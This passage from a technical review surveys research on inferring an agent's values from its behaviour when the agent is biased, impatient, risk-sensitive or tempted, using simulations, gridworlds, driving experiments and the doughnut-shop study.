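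Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals as quick routes. They measured how far the optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. In one version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, so none was close to optimal. With their method, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while with a maximum-entropy method it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. In another version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. The shortfall dropped from 0.428 to 0.002 with their method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

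They then trained a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems that used five tools. The training data came from demonstrators who each knew one tool. The model scored the correct solution higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than chance, because it learned to favour the demonstrators' common mistakes.

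The demonstrators in these tests were ignorant of different things, so each could fill gaps left by the others. But impatient travellers all err in the same direction, so watching a thousand of them take the shortcut in setting A would give the observer the same constraint as watching one.

How well that constraint works also depends on the declared limit. Suppose the observer judges setting A by the standard of a patient agent with γ = 0.99 and leaves the rewards in their original units. The shortcut's value is then 0.0904h − 0.294 lower than the detour's. If the observer declares a limit of 1, only values of h below about 14.3 remain, which excludes the true value of 60. Kim and colleagues assume that the limit is large enough not to rule out the correct reward. Keeping h = 60 would require a limit of at least 5.13, and at exactly 5.13 every value from zero to 60 remains feasible. Setting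 D would require a limit of at least 21.4.

The observer can't work out the right limit without knowing h, which is what they wanted to learn. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with a loose one and tightening it while checking how well the result performs. With a loose limit, the observer at least doesn't prejudge whether the shortcut-taker minds the illness at all.

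### Predicting the agent in a setting it hasn't faced

An observer who knows the agent's reward may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because the observer doesn't know what the agent believes about that setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much the observer can predict. Their observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that it is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each decision leads to in the setting where it was observed.

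One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants patients to do well. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. Of the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at the healthy level, half do well under treatment 0 and all do well under treatment 1. The AI must then treat people who also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to the healthy level.

The observer can't rule out either treatment, even though treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, because the AI has never seen what happens when the drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%. The AI might believe that all of them would do well under treatment 0 and none under treatment 1. Treatment 0 would then succeed for 20% + 60% = 80% of patients and treatment 1 for 40%. If it believes the opposite, treatment 1 would succeed for everyone and treatment 0 for 20%. Both beliefs fit everything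 the AI has seen and done, so its preference for treatment 1, measured as the difference in expected success, could lie anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this worst-case reasoning is exact. When the observer has no other information about the patient, they can rule out treatment 0 in favour of treatment 1 if and only if

P₁(healthy pressure, good outcome) + P₀(healthy pressure, bad outcome) − 1 > 0,

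where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities under each treatment in the original setting. In the example the left side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. If 90% of patients had naturally had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, it would have been 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could have been sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Prediction is therefore safest when the new setting resembles situations that were already common in the old one.

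The four forks avoid this problem only because we assume the agent knows the odds at each one. An agent that learned about the shortcut in dry weather may have correct beliefs about it in those conditions and still believe almost anything about the same path after a flood. If the agent then takes the flooded path, the observer can't tell whether it accepted a serious risk or saw none. Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone how harmful an agent believes its decisions to be.

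## Simulations with short-sighted artificial agents

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the agent's reward function and how it plans, and so can compare the inferred reward with the true one. Studies of people lack this check. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that testing an inference about real people would require first finding out what they value, which would rely on the same doubtful assumptions as the inference. An experimenter also can't make a person exactly as impatient or optimistic as a test requires.

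A simulated agent errs only in the ways its programmer chose, so a simulation can show how much a given bias distorts an inference, but not whether people or AI systems have that bias.

### Biases as changes to a planning rule

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman update, a rule for computing the best policy in an MDP:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value V of a state is what the best action there can be expected to bring: its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A program applies the rule to every state repeatedly until the values settle, which is called value iteration. Changing one part of the rule at a time gives a family of biased agents:

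| part changed | bias | effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| choice of the best action | Boltzmann rationality | sometimes picks worse actions |
| probabilities | illusion of control | thinks likely outcomes more certain than they are, or less |
| probabilities | optimism or pessimism | overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| reward | prospect bias | responds weakly to differences between large rewards, and weighs losses and gains differently |
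| sum of rewards | extremal | cares about the best single moment instead of the total |
| discounting | myopia (three versions) | has a lower γ, a fixed horizon or a hyperbolic discount |

The optimistic agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so it considers an illness less likely the worse the illness is. With ω = 0.1, a 10% chance of an illness worth −60 shrinks to about 0.03%. A patient agent takes the shortcut once it believes the chance is below 0.54%, so even this mild optimism would lead it to take the shortcut.

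The hyperbolic agent models human impatience less faithfully. In its version of the rule, a reward R that is t steps away is worth R/(1 + ktR). The reciprocal of this value is 1/R + kt, so moving one step closer to two rewards reduces both reciprocals by k, and the rewards' ranking never reverses. The tests by Chan and colleagues therefore cover impatience but not the present bias that makes an agent abandon its plans.

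### What a short-sighted agent can reveal

The first tests used 20 randomly generated MDPs with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible levels, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew the agent's bias and its exact strength, watched the agent for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the final probability it gave the true reward function.

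Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer learned more from the biased agent than from a perfectly rational one. They had expected the rational agent's values to be the easiest to infer. Optimism with ω = 3.16 did best on the longest demonstrations. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse, and the statistical comparison used the best strength of each bias, so the results show that a bias can help but not that it usually does.

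The reason is easiest to see on a frozen lake, a 5 × 5 grid with two goals worth between 0 and 4 and holes that carry a penalty of 10. The agent slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. When one goal is worth 4, the rational agent takes a detour around a hole to reach it, whether the other goal is worth 1 or 0. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes to the lesser goal if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0. The observer can therefore learn about the lesser goal's value only from the short-sighted agent's route.

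A driving simulation gave the same result. A car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer tried to infer which of four weights the driver put on maintaining speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars whatever the weight. Drivers that planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake when the weight was high enough. Full knowledge of the weight would have amounted to 1.386 units of information. The observer gained 0.696 units from the driver that planned three steps ahead, 0.562 from the one that planned five, and 0.004 from the one that planned seven.

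Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as large as possible. In their simplest case, one action gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the other gives no reward. A rational agent always takes the first action, whatever θ is, so its choices reveal nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so an observer can work out θ exactly from how often the agent takes it. This is why the observer at the fork could solve for h from frequencies but not from a single choice.

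Myopia helps the observer only if it puts the agent's tipping point between values of h that the observer is trying to tell apart. In setting C of the four forks, where the illness comes two steps later, the patient agent (γ = 0.99) takes the shortcut only if h is below 3, and the impatient agent (γ = 0.8) only if h is below 61. If the observer knows that h is 20, 60 or 100, the patient agent refuses the shortcut in all three cases, so the observer learns nothing from its choice, while the impatient agent refuses only at 100. If the candidates are 1, 2 and 5, the impatient agent always takes the shortcut, while the patient agent refuses only at 5. When the illness comes ten steps later, as in the original example, the impatient agent's tipping point rises to 364, and the observer learns almost nothing about h from its choice.

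### How a wrong model can be worse than no inference

In all these tests the observer knew the agent's bias. Chan and colleagues then had the observer make the usual assumption of Boltzmann rationality, with β = 10, while the agents kept their biases. The inferences became so poor that the observer could have done better by keeping its initial beliefs. The error from this wrong assumption was far larger than the differences in error between correctly modelled biases.

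Inferring an agent's values with a wrong model can be worse than not inferring them at all, because the model can make an observer confident as well as wrong. Suppose an observer at the original fork initially considers h equally likely to be 0, 20, 40 or 60, then sees the impatient agent with h = 60 take the shortcut once. Under the correct model, with γ = 0.8 and β = 1, the probability of 60 falls only from 25% to 24.8%. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 lowers it to 0.7%, because a patient agent that dreaded the illness so much would almost never take the shortcut. This observer's log loss rises from 1.4 to 4.9.

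On the frozen lake, the same mistake leads the observer to overrate the nearer goal. An agent that looks at most four steps ahead can see only that goal, so it walks there. A Boltzmann-rational agent would do that only if the nearer goal were worth nearly as much as the farther one, or more, so the observer infers that it is.

The model doesn't have to be exact to avoid this. An observer who assumed the right bias at the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong form of myopia, such as a low γ for an agent with a fixed horizon, also helped. Hong and colleagues later found a similarly gradual improvement in their grids and lander game.

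This result is encouraging for an observer with little data, but the remaining error matters more as data accumulates. If the observer at the fork assumes γ = 0.85 instead of 0.8, one trip through the shortcut lowers the probability of h = 60 only to 23.9%. After 100 trips at the agent's true frequencies, that probability is about 1.5%, because the observer has enough evidence to tell the candidates apart but interprets it with the wrong γ. The random MDP demonstrations were an easy test for an approximate model, since each had at most 30 steps and only three unknown numbers in known places.

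A newer simulation, in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), gives the wrong model more ways to fit the agent's behavior. The agent has to reach a goal without hitting cones or parked cars, but it doesn't attend to everything on the way. The rival IRL model assumes full attention. It is given the true reward, but can also fit a bonus for visiting patches of ice, a separate bonus for ice between cones, a discount rate, and two kinds of random error. Each of these can account for some of the effects of inattention, so an agent that crosses the ice because it didn't notice it may look like one that enjoys ice or doesn't care what happens later.

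### Learning how the agent plans

An observer who doesn't know which bias to assume might try to learn it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with a neural network as the planner. The network takes in a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate repeated Bellman updates, but training can change what each update does, so the network can learn to reproduce a particular agent's planning errors. With the network held fixed, the same training procedure can also adjust the reward until the predicted policy matches the observed one.

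Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem rules out learning both planner and reward with no further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments, and add one of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The observer first learns the planner on tasks where it knows what the agent wants, then uses that planner to infer rewards elsewhere.
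- **The agent is close to optimal.** The observer first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts planner and reward together to fit the observed behaviour.

In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Shah said that he couldn't state formally what planning "in the same way" means. A planner could have a separate instruction for every map and still count as one planner. In practice, the assumption means using a single neural network and relying on the tendency of such networks to learn simple rules. The method therefore relies partly on simplicity, and uses a second assumption to rule out reversed or empty rewards.

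Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets so that their rewards would be known. For someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, however they feel about money. This would be less reliable with the people of most interest here, who may misjudge odds.

The tests used random 14 × 14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the six kinds of agent, one was optimal, one could see only a short distance ahead, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. The fifth kind was overconfident. It overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, so it walked close to penalties it might slip into. The sixth was underconfident and underestimated that probability. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule.

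Shah and colleagues computed an optimal plan for each inferred reward and measured how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Four of the five methods below used the neural network, while the fifth used an exact planning algorithm and assumed a nearly optimal agent.

| agent | network, assumes optimal | network, assumes Boltzmann | network, learned from known rewards | network, learned from near-optimality | exact planner, assumes optimal |
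|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| short horizon | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| short horizon, noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

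On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. Shah and colleagues still concluded that the benefit was small compared with the loss from using a neural network, because the exact planner earned 98.1% with the optimal agent and the learned planners only about 87%. That comparison favours the exact planner, which correctly assumed that this agent was optimal. The exact planner also did best with the biased agents that made no random errors, but it failed badly with several of the noisy ones, and its average over all twelve agents was well below that of either learned planner.

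The scores are weaker evidence about biased agents than they seem. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality often worked because the agent ended up at the best square anyway. An observer who identifies that square can get nearly all the available reward without learning what any other square is worth. The noise-free agent with a short horizon often never saw the best square, and the exact planner did worse with that agent than with any other noise-free agent.

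The overconfident agents most resemble a traveller who underestimates the danger and takes the shortcut. Learning their planner from known rewards did worse than assuming optimality for the noise-free agents, and worse than assuming Boltzmann rationality for the noisy ones. The other learning method roughly matched the better of these two standard assumptions. The gains from learning therefore came mainly from agents with other biases, above all the noisy hyperbolic discounters.

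When Shah and colleagues dropped the assumption of near-optimality and trained the planner and reward together from scratch, the inferred reward earned 2.6%, about what a random reward would earn. Yet this version best predicted the agents' moves in new mazes. With the optimal agent, it predicted 72% of moves, against 60% to 64% for the versions that began from an assumption. The exact planner predicted only 26%, although its inferred reward earned 98.1%. Several moves are often equally good in these mazes, which lowers all the accuracies.

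Shah has since become more sympathetic to the Boltzmann model. He told Filan that a model of an agent mainly needs to give every action some probability and better actions a higher one. But he thought the Boltzmann model would probably give the wrong reward estimate for people with systematic biases, because a mistake they kept repeating would look like something they wanted to do.

Later work has moved away from learning a planner and then inverting it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) maps behaviour directly to reward, so the observer does not have to search for the reward each time it meets new behaviour. It still relies on known rewards, as the 2019 method did.

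### Telling luck from choice

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides a set of small environments that each expose one kind of failure in algorithms that learn from demonstrations. One of them, RiskyPath, is similar to the fork but is a simpler test of whether a method accounts for risk at all. The agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step route, or take a risky action that has an even chance of reaching the goal in one step or landing in a state worth −100.

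The RiskyPath test targets an assumption in maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used method from 2008. The method gives each trajectory, or whole course of events, a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is its total reward. This would make sense if the agent could choose among trajectories, but in RiskyPath it can only choose whether to take the risky action, not its outcome. The demonstrator is optimal and always takes the safe route, so the test doesn't show whether a method can infer a hasty agent's values.

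An agent that arrives early collects the goal's reward for one more step, so the lucky trajectory earns 1 more than the safe one. Under the true reward, the method therefore assigns the lucky trajectory about 2.7 times the probability of the safe one and almost no probability to the disaster, as if the agent could choose the gamble's outcome.

The method would make the same error at the fork. For the patient agent with h = 60, a lucky trip through the shortcut is worth 9.90, the detour 9.61, and an unlucky trip about −44. Scoring whole trips gives the lucky trip a probability of 57%, the detour 43%, and the unlucky trip almost zero. A Boltzmann-rational agent with the same values has to accept the risk of an unlucky trip when it chooses the shortcut, so it takes the shortcut 0.6% of the time.

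An observer who uses the method to infer an agent's values from its trips will mistake bad luck for a preference. Any agent that uses the shortcut will fall ill on about a tenth of its trips, so trips with illness will be about a ninth as common as trips without it. With γ = 0.99, an observer who scores whole trips can reproduce that ratio only if exp(−0.904h) = 1/9, which gives h ≈ 2.4. This figure depends on the odds of illness and the assumed discount rate, not on how the agent feels about being ill.

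Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times. Maximum-entropy IRL did poorly on RiskyPath, as they had predicted, but maximum causal entropy IRL, a 2010 revision of the method, did well. The revised method assigns probabilities to actions given the agent's current state, and averages over what might follow. The maximum-entropy agents in Cao and colleagues' proofs are also of this revised type. The other algorithms avoided the problem too, because they process one state and action at a time.

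Freire and colleagues scored the policy each algorithm learned, so an algorithm could pass RiskyPath by copying the demonstrator's actions, without inferring any reward. But a method that fails the test shouldn't be used to decide whether someone minds a risk they took.

### Fitting the planning horizon along with the reward

The observer's most damaging wrong guess so far has been about the discount rate, which suggests estimating the rate instead of assuming it. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) fit the reward and the discount rate together and found that the best rate for the observer to use is often not the agent's own.

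Their theorem concerns an expert with discount rate γ₀ and an observer who uses a lower rate γ and has seen N of the expert's choices. The loss is the value the expert would give up, by its own standards, if it followed the inferred policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √(log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N) + R_max(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)),

where R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term comes from limited data. It grows with γ, because an observer who considers longer plans has more policies to choose from and can more easily fit accidents in the data. The second term comes from using the wrong discount rate, and falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The best choice can therefore lie somewhere below γ₀.

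The bound is loose because, with γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times R_max, while no policy can earn more than 100 times R_max in total. Counting policies also requires restricting the rewards. Xu and colleagues note that with arbitrary rewards any policy could be optimal, as with the greedy agent that is rewarded for whatever it does.

Their experiments support the idea better than the bound does. They used four kinds of grid world with γ₀ = 0.99 and ten random environments of each kind. The observer tried 20 discount rates, fitted a reward at each on 80% of the data, and kept the rate that best predicted the expert's actions in the other 20%. In every task and with every amount of data, the best rate was below 0.99. The rate the observer chose did almost as well as one chosen by checking against the expert's actions in every state.

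The method is useful for imitation but risky for diagnosing short-sightedness. These experts were patient, yet the observer matched their actions best by treating them as more short-sighted than they were. Anyone who took the fitted discount rate as a fact about the agent would wrongly conclude that it was short-sighted. Xu and colleagues measured how well the observer matched the expert's actions, but didn't test whether the fitted reward was the expert's. With plentiful data, one of their two algorithms did well even at very low discount rates, because it could reward each observed action directly without explaining its purpose.

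An observer can learn more about what agents value by watching several who want the same thing but differ in patience. Cao and colleagues showed that two such agents can reveal their shared reward if the observer knows both discount rates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the rates are unknown. Its example is intensive-care staff who all want patients to recover but differ in how soon they take patients off a ventilator.

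The smallest test has a starting state and three actions. The first leads straight to a final state worth 10, with a 95% chance of success on each try. The second passes through a state worth 6 first, with a 90% chance, and the third through a state worth 7, with a 60% chance. A failed attempt uses up a step, and the agent tries again. The first action is best for γ below about 0.43, the second up to about 0.88, and the third above that.

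Yao and colleagues first extended a standard method that searches for the reward that makes each expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest total margin. Given one expert of each kind, it returned discount rates of 0, 1 and 1, and a reward of 10 for the final state and 0 for the two states on the way. This solution is degenerate because an agent with γ = 1 doesn't mind how long it takes to reach the final state, so all three actions are worth exactly 10 to it. The method therefore represented two experts with different habits as the same agent, indifferent to which action it takes.

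To exclude such solutions, Yao and colleagues require each expert's policy to be strictly better than every other expert's in at least one state, and maximise the smallest of these advantages. The revised method found rates of 0, 0.35 and 1, and rewards of 8.83 and 10 for the states on the way. In 100 versions of the problem with new odds and discount rates, planning with the inferred reward lost 0.9% of the achievable value on average, compared with 21% for the degenerate reward.

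The fitted rates were in the right order but often had the wrong values. The middle expert's true rate had to lie between 0.43 and 0.87, but the method estimated it at 0.35. A second method, for experts whose choices were partly random, estimated true rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. An observer could use such results to tell which of three people is the most impatient, but not how impatient that person is.

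Yao and colleagues also tested how many experts the observer needs. They tried every combination of discount rates in steps of 0.01 for the experts with some randomness, and checked whether any reward could reproduce all the policies exactly. With three experts, only the true rates worked in any of the three domains. With two experts in the small test, every pair of different rates worked, each with its own reward, so the observer would have had no warning that a pair was wrong. About 40% of those rewards led to a loss of more than half the achievable value in new versions of the problem. Two experts may not have been enough because this test, like the fork, gives the agent a real choice in only one state.

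That result depends on having exact policies. The second method accepts an approximate match to the experts' behaviour, so it allows more combinations of rates, which is how its estimates could be so far from the truth. Maximising the likelihood of the observed actions, which is more common, has a further problem. In the version Yao and colleagues analyse, the discount rate also sets how much later actions count in the score, so the true rates and reward don't necessarily get the best score, even with unlimited data.

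Another test shows that taking risks does not by itself indicate impatience. An agent walks towards a reward of 20 beside a cliff, where each move may go astray and a fall carries a penalty of 10. The patient agent walks along the edge, while the impatient one stays away from it, because the harm would come at once and discounting shrinks the later reward. At the fork, the reward comes first, so discounting shrinks the harm instead. An observer therefore has to know when each consequence arrives before inferring anything about an agent's patience from the risks it takes.

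All these methods give an agent the same horizon for every decision. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) instead models an agent as a mix of planners that share one reward but look different distances ahead, with weights that depend on the state. Each planner also has a learned estimate of the value beyond its horizon, so even one with a short horizon doesn't completely ignore the later future. This describes an agent that plans carefully at home and hastily at the fork more naturally than a single γ does. The method extends an earlier one that can recover a reward up to potential shaping when every action has a deterministic outcome. That guarantee doesn't cover a shortcut that only sometimes causes illness.

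## Experiments with human subjects

Unlike simulations, experiments with people can show which biases people have, but experimenters usually don't know a person's reward function, so they can't check an inference against it. Instead, they have compared their inferences with other people's judgements, tested whether the inferences predict what the person does next, or set the rewards themselves by paying people for points.

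### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) studies temptation using a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop, D1 and D2. The shortest way to the café runs past D2. Alice, a naive agent, starts along this route but stops at D2 and eats doughnuts. This is odd whatever she likes best, because D1 was closer to where she started. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar preferences, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids D2.

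Each place has one utility on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is tempting now and regrettable afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that doughnuts bring +10 and then −7, while the café brings +2 and then +8. Without discounting, the café is worth 10 and the doughnuts 3. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, Alice's valuations change as she walks:

| where Alice is | doughnuts at D2 | café |
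|---|---|---|
| at the start, 5 steps from D2 and 7 from the café | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| 1 step from D2 and 3 from the café | 2.67 | 2.10 |

Beth foresees the reversal. If the longer route takes nine steps, it is worth 0.93 to her at the start, while D1, four steps away, is worth 0.83. She therefore takes the longer route.

Beth's detour works as a commitment device, which the original fork lacked. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that economists often take demand for such devices as evidence of present bias in people who foresee it. The paper's method for inferring present bias from choices relies on the agent being sophisticated, and doesn't readily extend to agents like Alice.

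Evans and colleagues built an observer that can consider both types. It compares many possible walkers, which differ in the utilities they give each place, their beliefs about what is open, their discount parameter k, how reliably they choose the better option, and their type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). A walker values an action a in state s by

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

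where d is the delay from the present, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the walker expects to take there. The two time-inconsistent types differ only in how they predict a′. A naive walker predicts it with the delay set to d + 1, as if its later self would still discount from today's position. A sophisticated walker sets the delay to zero, as its later self really will.

The observer starts with a uniform prior over a limited range for each unknown and then applies Bayes' rule:

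P(walker | path) ∝ P(path | walker) × P(walker).

The result is a joint distribution, so the observer can see which explanations depend on each other. If Alice knows the town, her path means she is either naive or extremely erratic. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set off for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past D2. Beth's path implies a similar balance between how much she values the café and how steeply she discounts. If she valued the café only a little, she would have gone straight for doughnuts, and if she valued it a great deal, she could have passed D2 safely.

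A false belief could also explain Beth's path. If she loved noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed, she might have gone there first and then settled for the café. If she knew it was closed, her path gives no information about how much she likes noodles.

### Two visits to the doughnut shop and one to the café

Evans and colleagues next showed the observer three walks by the same person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that this person prefers the café.

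The model reaches this conclusion because Beth's walk to the café is a detour. If she simply preferred doughnuts, she would have had no reason to take it, and the observer would have to attribute it to random error. The detour makes sense if she prefers the café but is easily tempted, in which case she might well give in on the other two days. The probability rises above 0.59 if the observer initially considers large random errors less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts. It treats the detour as noise, which also makes its predictions of future walks vague.

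A probability of 0.59 favours the café by only about 1.4 to 1. The figure also depends on comparing undiscounted utilities, which attributes the extra pull of a nearby doughnut to the walker's planning rather than their values.

### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues tested whether these inferences are reasonable by asking people to make them. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's path. They knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the town, and had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest ratings for Alice's path, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's. The other three explanations were a wish for variety, a taste for long walks and a simple preference for doughnuts. But participants did not have to infer the walker's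 preferences from this path alone or come up with temptation as an explanation themselves.

In the second experiment, people saw one path, with no earlier walks and no assurance that the walker knew what was open, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. The model could represent all but a few of their explanations, and its three most plausible explanations for each path matched theirs. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation for both paths. For example, Alice might not have known about D1, or might have liked D2 better. The model ranks temptation lower because temptation produces these paths only within a narrow range of utilities.

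In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and said which place the walker preferred. Evans and colleagues compare the 54% of answers that favored the café with the model's 59%. This similarity is limited evidence for the model, because if each person gave one answer, 54% is 27 people out of 50, which is indistinguishable from an even split. The share of people who chose the café also doesn't show how confident each person was, so it measures something different from the model's 59%. But the experiment does count against the idea that people judge preferences by counting visits, since hardly anyone using that rule would have chosen the café.

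These results don't show that the model recovers a walker's true values. Alice and Beth are fictional walkers drawn as lines on a map, so they have no values to recover. Even with a real walker, the judges and the model could agree because both assume, for example, that people who give in to temptation act against their own wishes. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that we couldn't tell from the walker's behaviour whether that assumption is true. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for further work.

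### Drivers who expect the car ahead to brake

Temptation distorts how people weigh delays. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) instead study how people respond to risk, and they test their inferences by predicting what real people do next.

They assume that a person considers a whole set of possible probabilities, called a risk envelope, and judges each option by its worst expected cost over that set:

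ρ(Z) = the largest value of E_q[Z] for any q in the envelope,

where Z is the uncertain cost of the option and E_q[Z] is its average if the probabilities are q. If the envelope contains only the true odds, the person is indifferent to risk. If it contains every possible set of odds, the person prepares for the worst outcome. Envelopes between these extremes represent different degrees of caution.

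Suppose a patient agent at the fork, with γ = 0.99, minds the illness very little, so that h = 1. If it used the true 10% chance of illness, it would take the shortcut. But if its envelope runs from 10% to 50%, it uses 50%. Its expected loss from illness is then 0.45, more than the 0.29 it gains by arriving early, so it takes the detour. An observer who assumes the agent is indifferent to risk must conclude that h is above 3.25.

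The choice at the fork depends only on h multiplied by the highest probability in the envelope, so it can't separate caution from dislike of the illness. The observer could separate them by offering the agent a choice between certain illness and a loss of known size at the same moment. The agent then has no odds to distort, and the delay affects both options equally. If the agent prefers the illness to any loss greater than 1, then h is 1, and its refusal of the shortcut must mean that it treats a 10% chance as at least about a third.

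Singh and colleagues generalise this by writing a person's cost as a weighted sum of known features, such as being too close to another car. The data constrain the products of feature weights and probabilities. Because the weights sum to 1, and so do the probabilities, summing the products over outcomes gives the weights, and summing them over features gives the probabilities. The results are exact only if the observer has recovered the products exactly. In a simulation with 200 observed choices, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones.

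In the experiment, ten people used a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30% chance each of holding its speed, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. The drivers knew about these manoeuvres but not how likely each was. After about a minute of practice, they drove for a minute to provide training data and another minute to test the predictions.

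Singh and colleagues compared their risk-sensitive model with one that assumed drivers were indifferent to risk and knew the true odds. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leading car more accurately for all ten drivers, reducing the error by 2.6% to 22%, with an average of about 11%. For relative speed, the change ranged from a 0.3% increase in error to a 23% reduction. The improvements were largest for the most cautious drivers.

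Two of those drivers show how the extra flexibility affects the inferred values. One stayed about six car lengths behind the leading car and acted as if it had a 50% to 85% chance of braking. Both models inferred nearly the same feature weights for this driver, so the better predictions came from the distorted odds. For another cautious driver, the two models inferred different weights. The risk-neutral model put 0.19 of the total weight on being too close and 0.23 on falling too far behind, while the risk-sensitive model put 0.07 and 0.64 on them. An observer using the risk-neutral model would thus have concluded that this driver disliked being too close more than twice as much as an observer using the risk-sensitive model would have.

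The models were tested only on prediction, so nobody knows which weights are right. The risk-sensitive model is also more flexible, which makes it more able to fit chance patterns in a minute of driving. Singh and colleagues attribute some of its errors to overfitting, though these errors occurred mainly when the cars were far apart and a collision was unlikely.

The envelope also combines two explanations that the fork example keeps separate. A driver who acts as if braking has a 70% chance may know the true odds and be cautious, or may have the wrong odds, since nobody told them the right ones. If the envelope excludes the true odds, it reflects a false belief. The method therefore helps separate how much someone dislikes an outcome from how they treat its odds, but it doesn't explain why they treat the odds that way.

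### Choosing what the leading car does

Observed actions rule out envelopes, but many rule out only those that earlier actions had already ruled out. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the observer influence the situation instead of waiting for an informative one. For each manoeuvre the observer could make next, their method predicts which part of the envelope's boundary the person's response would test. It then favours manoeuvres that test the least explored parts.

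In simulations with six randomly generated combinations of environment and agent, the active method reduced prediction error faster than random manoeuvres, and its results varied less between runs. There is much less evidence from human drivers. Chen and colleagues found that people changed their driving style between sessions, which made it difficult to compare the two methods fairly. They instead recorded continuous drives with randomly chosen manoeuvres and examined afterwards which moments had been informative. In one, a driver kept going fast for about four seconds while closing in on the leading car, which suggested that the driver thought the car was unlikely to brake. The active method would have favoured the manoeuvre that came next, but it never chose one for a real driver.

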